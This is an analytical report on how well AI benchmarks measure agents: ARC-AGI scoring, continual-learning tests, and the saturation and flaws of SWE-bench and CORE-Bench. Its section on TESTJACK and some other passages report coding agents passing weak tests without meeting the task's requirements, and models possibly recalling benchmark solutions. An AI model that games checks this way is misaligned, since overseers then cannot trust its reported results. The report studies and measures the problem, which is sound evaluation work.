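Benchmark scores predict performance on everyday work much less accurately than performance on other benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the 80% horizon. One converts a model's score on Epoch's index into a METR horizon, and the other uses data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the estimate from Google's.

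This gap is too large to come only from errors in METR's human completion times, which would account for a factor of two or three. The difference in the kind of work is probably a bigger cause. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

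The two estimates that Naam compares cover different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that METR's horizons are wrong. Company staff may give a model work that nobody could finish, an objection that Naam discusses. Staff also have background knowledge that METR's contractors lack, so the same job may take them less time. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do eight hours of office work.

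### Across generations and between close rivals

A fixed-question score can support a prediction across model generations when the difference between models is large. The line fitted to the other five Gemma models predicts a Tau2 score of 87% for Gemma 4 31B. The actual score was ten points lower but still far above Gemma 3 27B's 16.2%, so replacing the older model because of the prediction would have been the right choice.

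If time horizons double every 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. That is tolerable when comparing models released two years apart, but it could easily exceed the difference between two models released in the same month.

Predicting how large the next gain will be is harder than recognizing a large gain. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

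The Gemma figures give a rough idea of how far apart two models' BBEH scores must be to predict which will do better on Tau2. The fitted line's typical error is about seven points for one model and ten for the difference between two, so a BBEH lead of less than about 20 points is weak evidence of a lead on Tau2. Allowing for the small sample of six models would raise that threshold, and models from different developers probably need an even larger lead.

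The best way to choose between two models with similar scores is to test both on the work they would do. With 50 tasks per model and success rates of around 70%, a gap of more than about 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Running each task several times also shows which failures a retry could fix and which tasks the buyer should leave to people.

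## Measuring adaptation and learning during use

An agent that handles a company's expense claims may need to adapt in three ways. It may have to apply a new rule stated in its instructions, such as a lower limit on hotel costs. If nobody has told it the rule, it has to work out the limit from the claims the system rejects. It should also remember the limit when it handles a different claim next month. People call all three learning, but an agent can be good at one and bad at the others, so each needs its own test.

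### Applying a rule that the question states

Kazemi and colleagues describe "learning on the fly" as learning something new from the information in the prompt and using it to solve a problem. They list it as a main skill for three of BBEH's 23 tasks. The clearest case is multi-step arithmetic, which uses invented operations. One of them, written @, has this definition:

a @ b = (a − b) × b if a [] b is less than 2, and (b − a) × a otherwise.

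The question also defines [], another invented operation. If 5 [] 3 is less than 2, then 5 @ 3 is (5 − 3) × 3, or 6. Otherwise, it is (3 − 5) × 5, or −10. The question also explains how to combine operations, so that 5 @* 3 means (5 @ 3) × 3. The model has to evaluate three long expressions built this way and combine the results.

The task tests whether a model can use new information, because ordinary arithmetic isn't enough to get the answer. But the model doesn't have to discover the operations, since the question defines them all, and it doesn't need to remember them afterwards. The scores may also have little to do with learning. DeepSeek R1 got 46.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 9.5% with the same definitions, probably because R1 was better at finishing a long calculation without mistakes, not because it better understood what @ means.

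### Working out a rule from examples

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that now runs the series, people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds on one from version 2, which came out in March 2025.

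These are still fixed questions with fixed answers. The model can't get another example or test a guess. In the expense case, this would be like getting a list of accepted and rejected claims instead of submitting claims to see which are accepted.

The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, scored about 20% on version 1. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, which runs to November 20, 2026, ten entries share the top version 1 score of 98.5%. The best score on version 2 is 95.8%.

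Practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of this rise. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI's data files use those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those.

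### Games without instructions

Version 3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what winning means or what the keys do.

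A model therefore has to press something and watch what changes. For example, one button might rotate a shape, and a gate might open when the shape matches a pattern elsewhere on the grid. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Nothing moves while the model is thinking, so quick reactions don't help.

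The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

### Scoring actions against people

A model that tried every combination of keys might eventually win without understanding anything, so the score depends on how many actions the model needs. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, gives the official formula for one level:

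level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. The formula in the version 3 paper puts the square outside the brackets, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

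A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing early levels quickly doesn't make up for failing later ones.

| Result in a five-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| All levels, with as many actions as people | 100% |
| All levels, with twice as many | 25% |
| All levels, with five times as many | 4% |
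| First three levels, with as many actions as people | 40% |
| First three levels, with twice as many | 10% |

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A low score can therefore mean that a model understood nothing or that it learned slowly. The number of completed levels can help distinguish these cases.

The formula also doesn't count reasoning, so a model can reason for an hour between two key presses without lowering its score. This makes sense when actions are risky or slow, as with an agent that sends real payments, but less sense when computing is the main expense.

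### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on version 3. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2 at its maximum effort setting. The foundation had time to run version 3 only at the "high" setting, but this difference explains little of the gap, because Opus 5 still scored 97.5% and 88.3% on the fixed puzzles of versions 1 and 2 at high effort.

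Since then, the leading models have reached the top of version 3 too.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
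| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.6 matched or beat Opus 5 on the fixed puzzles but got only about a quarter of Opus 5's score on the games. Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored within about two points of each other on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Someone with only the puzzle scores could not have predicted either gap. Part of the gap between Sonnet and Inkling may come from the software around the models, which the results page doesn't specify.

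### What a model remembers between actions

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds for the same model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations.

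| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly every game. With the Standard harness, it probably lost much of what it had worked out, because its notes were incomplete. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

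The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had run with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and an agent in normal use can also keep its earlier reasoning. The adapter score is more relevant to a buyer whose agent will work that way, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

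With a scaffold that Duke University researchers wrote for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own scaffold. According to *Schema* (2026), the organizers don't release the private games for general academic use, so the company probably ran the 25 public ones. The foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, and has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human games.

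### Winning a level for the wrong reason

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two earlier models failed. ARC Prize staff wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

The most common failure was to identify an action's effect but not its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the target pattern. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a shape-matching game as the arcade game Breakout.

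Models could beat some levels with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanism, pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on targets until it ran out of actions. A test that counted only completed levels would have recorded the first level as successful learning, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

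GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome these problems by September. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, listing each object's position and the planned order of moves.

### What 100% on the games leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement accurately says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says that this doesn't prove human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win. An agent using an expense system, by contrast, may face rules that change without notice, and nobody may ever confirm that it understood them.

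As with the earlier puzzles, training on similar games could explain part of the rise since March. The foundation tries to account for this by excluding systems built specifically for the games, but it can't see a company's training data. Making the private games different from the public ones reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Cost also limits the comparison with people. Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, but its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set that the foundation uses to test commercial models, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

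Finally, a model has to carry what it learns from one level to the next, but each game starts afresh with new rules. A perfect score therefore can't show whether an agent will be better at its job in a month.

### How researchers score continual learning

To test whether a system keeps what it learns, researchers give it tasks one after another and retest it along the way. They record the results in a table with a row for each stage and a column for each task. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

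| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| After learning task 1 | **60** | 35 | 32 |
| After learning task 2 | 55 | **70** | 45 |
| After learning task 3 | 50 | 65 | **80** |

The numbers in bold are the scores on each task just after the system learned it. Three measures summarize the table:

- Average final accuracy is the mean of the last row: (50 + 65 + 80) / 3 = 65.
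- Backward transfer is the average change in earlier tasks by the end. Task 1 fell from 60 to 50 and task 2 from 70 to 65, so it is (−10 − 5) / 2 = −7.5. A negative number means that the system forgot, and a positive one means that later tasks improved its work on earlier ones.
- Forward transfer is the average head start on tasks the system hasn't learned yet. Task 2 stood at 35 just before its turn, compared with 30 at the start, and task 3 at 45 compared with 30. The result is (5 + 15) / 2 = 10.

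If there are T tasks and a_{i,j} is the score on task j after stage i, backward transfer is the average of a_{T,j} − a_{j,j} over all tasks but the last. Forward transfer is the average of a_{j−1,j} − a_{0,j} over all tasks but the first.

No single measure is enough to assess learning during use. A system that ignores all experience forgets nothing, so its backward transfer is zero, which is a decent score. A strong model can have high average final accuracy without having learned anything during the test.

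The definitions also vary. *LifeMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, defines backward transfer as above, so it can be positive or negative. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts gains and losses separately, so its backward transfer can't be negative. In the example, its backward transfer would be 0 and its forgetting 7.5.

### The same agent with and without its memory

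The most direct way to measure learning is to run the same agent twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once without. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six sequences of tasks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

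The benchmark's main measure is the normalized gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 without memory and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, its gain is 15 of the 60 possible points, or 25%. This table gives the average gain over the six sequences, with 95% intervals.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
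| Complete history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Complete history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
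| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the complete history works better than special memory systems. The table supports this for ACE and for the notepad with GPT-5.4. But Mem0 matched the complete history on gain at the same cost, and the intervals of the top four overlap. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly, the top two both have a gain of 24.1%. Each sequence has only tens of tasks, and the complete history would stop fitting into the prompt if the sequences were much longer.

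The agents often failed to correct early mistakes. In the database sequence, they made wrong assumptions about the tables and kept them even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when earlier experience is misleading. To measure how tasks affect each other, they first showed three models one task as a worked example before another and checked whether the score on the second rose or fell. They then built sequences of 100 tasks, 70% of which either helped or harmed performance on one test task. The agent attempted this test task at the start, again after five helpful tasks, and then every six to 12 tasks. It couldn't store anything from the test task, so any change in its score had to come from the other tasks.

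All eight agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with different memory systems. On programming tasks with mostly helpful histories, the model without memory scored 70.2% on average. The best agent scored 73.9% and the worst 65.6%, and four of the eight did worse than the model alone.

An agent's score can rise overall even if the agent loses part of an earlier gain. With mostly harmful histories, HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves relevant past tasks, had an average score on the test task 7.0 points higher than at the start. But its forgetting was 16.2 points and its backward transfer was 6.0. Given how these measures are defined, the five helpful tasks must have raised its score by about 17 points, of which it later lost about ten.

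The best memory system also depended on the type of task. AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, had the highest average on programming but scored below the model without memory on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. A buyer therefore can't assume a memory feature that helped with one job will help with another.

### Work that builds on earlier work

*Continual Learning Bench* and *PATH-Bench* use fairly short tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a job, with 120 professional assignments of five levels each. In one, a chip designer's team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes missing from that version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, checks security and writes a notice for customers. Later levels require results from earlier ones, and the agent must pass each level before attempting the next.

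The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its memory throughout. The best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one try each. In a separate run that gave it feedback and a second try after a failure, it passed 47.7% and finished all five levels of 28 assignments.

These scores measure performance on long, connected work, and it isn't clear how much of that performance comes from learning. *Continual Learning Exam* includes no run in which the agent starts each assignment with an empty memory, and notes that such a comparison would be needed to isolate the effect of learning. The gain from a second try doesn't isolate it either, because it combines the benefits of feedback and of trying again. The scaffold clearly matters, though. Across the same six models, agents passed 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent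 scaffold and 16.8% with OpenClaw.

The marking adds some uncertainty. An AI agent checks an average of 27 requirements per level, and the level counts as passed only if all are met. The checker agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its disagreements were independent, it would agree with people on all 27 only about 42% of the time. The final verdicts should match more often than that, since one wrong judgment doesn't change the result if the work fails another requirement anyway, but the 96.9% figure still makes the marking look more reliable than it is.

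None of these three benchmarks tested agents that learn by changing the model's weights. *MemoryBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark in which a language model plays users who give feedback, also found that existing memory systems used that feedback poorly. These results are about memory outside the model, so they can't show how well an agent would learn if its developer retrained it on its own work every week.

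### Why these tests are hard to repeat

The order of the tasks can change the agents' ranking. In a small trial, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders. An agent called Clin had the best average in one order and the worst in the other. BBEH doesn't have this problem, because a model without memory gives the same answers in any order, apart from chance. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs and varied the order. *Continual Learning Exam* used one fixed order, so some of the smaller differences it reports between agents may depend on that order.

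An agent's state can also spoil a comparison. Its memory, files and databases have to be identical at the start of each run, because something left over from an earlier run could give away answers. Within a run, a network fault that makes the agent record a false lesson in the third of 100 tasks may hurt its performance on the remaining 97, whereas a fault during one BBEH question affects only that question.

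Filling in the complete table for 100 tasks is also expensive, because it means testing all 100 after every stage, or 10,000 task runs for one sequence. Yang and colleagues avoided this by retesting only one task, but their main experiment still took at least 800,000 task runs. The best agent's second run on *Continual Learning Exam* cost $721 and took 59 hours of working time. Repeating it five times to measure the effect of chance would cost about $3,600 for one agent.

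### Where a fixed set still works

Many agents start every job with an empty memory and fixed weights. Continual learning doesn't matter for these agents, so developers can choose between models using fixed-question benchmarks and agent tests. BBEH's arithmetic and board game tasks are also relevant if the agent will mostly follow written rules.

A developer who retrains a model on a company's work can also run a fixed test set such as BBEH before and after, to check whether the training has damaged the model's general reasoning. If the score falls from 70% to 60%, the model has lost some of that ability, even if it has improved at the new work. The same check works for an agent with memory, as long as the agent can't store the test questions. Otherwise, its second score might be higher only because it remembers them.

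A buyer who wants to know whether an agent learns on the job can run a small version of the memory comparison. The agent does perhaps 20 related tasks from the actual work twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before each task. If it completes 14 with memory and 11 without, the difference could easily be chance, so the trial is worth repeating with the tasks in several different orders.

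## Deciding whether to keep, rescore or replace a saturated benchmark

Agent benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks can also stop separating the best models. In September 2024, the scores of the ten best agents on the official leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, spanned 19.2 percentage points. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and Dong and colleagues found that no two of them differed by more than chance could explain. They found the same for the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

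The best of the ten agents solved about four-fifths of the repairs and all ten together solved 91%, so some tasks remained unsolved. The official leaderboard also omits some of the best results. Digital Applied (2026) lists June scores from other leaderboards, from 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 to 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in fifth place. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although differences in scaffold may explain part of it.

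When models tie on a benchmark, its makers can replace the tasks with harder ones, keep the tasks and measure more than accuracy, change the scoring, or renew the questions. The right choice depends on what caused the tie.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench tasks come from changes to public software projects. The agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. Many of the original tasks from 2023 had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good repairs. OpenAI therefore had experts screen 1,699 of the original tasks and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

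OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They judged 59.4% of these to be flawed. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name is not in the problem description, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. The leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions from memory.

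These flaws make very high scores suspicious. OpenAI considered 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible because of them. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of these. The model may have worked out the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced longer tasks from 41 software projects, some of them private. Most top models scored over 70% on Verified at the time, but on the new test GPT-5 scored only 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%. This left a lot of room for improvement, but the two leading models were nearly tied from the start.

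| Benchmark | Date of score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public tasks | September 2025 | 23.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public tasks | about eight months later | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full | autumn 2026 | 99.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 HARD | autumn 2026 | 98.0% |

The V2 scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard. The top three models on V2 Full score between 99.1% and 99.4%, with error margins of about half a point, so they are tied at the ceiling. On V2 HARD, Claude Opus 5 leads with 98.0%, and the next two models each score 92.2%. V2 is a different test from the original Pro, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure how much models improved.

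Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the original Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

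*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of 34.1% also includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint. Excluding those tasks lowers OpenAI's estimate to 24.7%, close to the top of the audit's range. Some of Pro's apparent difficulty therefore came from faulty tasks.

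### Repairs that pass but don't meet the requirements

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents pass without doing what the task asked. For each passing repair, an AI agent compares the code with the task description and writes new tests for any requirement the code seems to miss. It keeps a test only if the official solution passes it. A second agent then checks that the description asks for the behavior being tested. A repair that fails a test meeting both conditions counts as a false pass.

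| Benchmark | False passes, as a share of all passes | Score before audit | Score after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

The first two rows use the same model and scaffold, so the move from Verified to Pro made false passes nearly four times as common. False passes were even more common on DeepSWE, although its makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak tests. One likely reason is that longer tasks have more requirements, so an agent has more chances to miss one that no test covers.

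These corrected scores are probably too low, because Yao and colleagues looked only for false passes and didn't restore correct repairs that had failed. The rate of false passes also depends on the audit. Dong and colleagues report that another set of strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing repairs on Verified, more than twice the 7.6% in the table. However, the two audits covered different agents, and Yao and colleagues argue that this other method can penalize choices that the description leaves open.

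Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. The trail would include the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset. The second score is especially useful when a new version comes out because it shows how much of a drop in scores comes from broken tasks.

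### A replacement that separated the models again

Replacing a benchmark can work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives six models' scores on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
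| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. The top two are still close to each other but are now far ahead of the others. The official solutions change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1, and the grading puts more weight on thoroughness, so the wider gaps may come partly from skills the old version hardly tested.

Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the test, so an independent audit would be valuable. Still, running the same models on both versions is good practice, because readers need the old scores to tell whether the new version separates models better or is just harder.

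### What CORE-Bench measured after agents solved it

A solved benchmark can still help researchers find its faults and compare agents on things other than accuracy. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried both on CORE-Bench Hard in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Each of the benchmark's 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and report a particular result.

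Of the 45 tasks, the researchers found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. Four had both, so 31 tasks were affected. One answer key gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. Another question asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order.

Most of these faults would have been hard to find earlier. Weaker agents often got stuck installing the software, so they never got far enough to use a shortcut or have a correct answer marked wrong. When stronger agents failed, the researchers could see from the logs that problems with the benchmark caused some of the failures.

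Version 1.1 has 39 tasks, after 16 were removed, 15 corrected and ten added. The best agent solved all 39 and several others missed only one, so the ceiling on these tasks was not an effect of bad grading.

Nadgir and colleagues also made a set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering, and found that the top five agents were statistically tied there too. That is weak evidence because the set is so small. The rule they used, which comes from Akhtar and colleagues, would have counted a fifth-place score of 54% as tied with a top score of 100%.

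On version 1.1, accuracy still depended heavily on the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| The model developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |

No scaffold was best for every model. CORE-Agent gave the best result with Opus 4.6 but by far the worst with GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied in some of these comparisons, but GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort for both its 51.3% and 94.9% scores. Updating a scaffold can also change scores. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one.

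Agents with the same score can also fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across all three models, CORE-Agent's most common failure was reporting the wrong result, while OpenCode often ran out of time or couldn't install the software. A buyer might fix OpenCode's failures with a longer time limit, but would need someone to check CORE-Agent's answers.

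### Reliability, cost and help for people

To measure reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times on each task. These agents passed 93% of the time on average but reported an average confidence in their answers of only 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

The most accurate of the five agents was also the most consistent, so measuring consistency didn't change which one ranked first. Cost did separate tied agents. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dong and colleagues found that the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four agents tied in the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

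Nadgir and colleagues then tested how much an agent helps people. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with an agent. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The agent finished the work without help in 19 of its 25 sessions.

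The five participants helped write the paper and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how hard they worked. The trial measured time but not whether the results were right, because the papers had no verified answers. It tested only one agent, so it can help a buyer decide whether to use an agent but not which one.

Researchers who keep a saturated benchmark such as CORE-Bench can still use it to measure an agent's cost and reliability. However carefully they do this, they need harder tasks to learn whether the agent could handle a harder project.

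### Scoring results beyond the reference solution

Most agent tests record only whether a run passed. Dong and colleagues argue that this causes much of the saturation, for two reasons. A pass or fail carries so little information that a few hundred tasks can't separate agents of similar ability. Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for beating the reference solution, so an excellent result counts the same as one that barely passes.

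For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, compares the time with a threshold and then discards it. Dong and colleagues propose using the measured quantity in the score:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

- J is the measured result, such as the runtime.
- J_base is the result of a simple baseline, which scores 0.
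- J_ref is the result of an expert's solution, which scores 1.
- G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original query takes 80 seconds and the expert's version takes 20. A pass-or-fail test requires the agent to match the expert.

| Agent's result | Pass or fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
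| 10 seconds | Pass | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 |
| 1 second, with wrong data | Fail | 0 |

Because the score is logarithmic, halving the runtime adds half a point here, whether from 80 seconds to 40 or from 10 to 5. A linear score, (80 − J)/(80 − 20), would give 1.17 for 10 seconds and could never exceed 1.33, so it would hardly reward runtimes faster than the expert's.

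The one-second query would score 3.16 without the upper limit of 3. The limit matters more when the expert barely improved on the baseline. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speed, the expert's code was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed would score about 693 without the limit, so that one task could decide the ranking.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, each made up of models that the test can't distinguish.

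| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest performance | 3 |
| Pass if the result matches the median human | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human and none beyond | 1 |
| Graded score with credit beyond the human | 3 |

Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests under the pass-or-fail rule, although nearly half of all runs did better than the median human. Partial credit below the human level didn't help because the best models were already above that level. Dong and colleagues are confident that the graded score separates the models into at least two tiers, but with only 40 tasks they are less sure of the third.

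This result shows how much information a pass mark can discard, but ALE-Bench's official score was already graded. A better test is whether grading separates models on a benchmark scored as pass or fail. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and printed the quantities that the tests normally discard. On one task, three tied models passed every run, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

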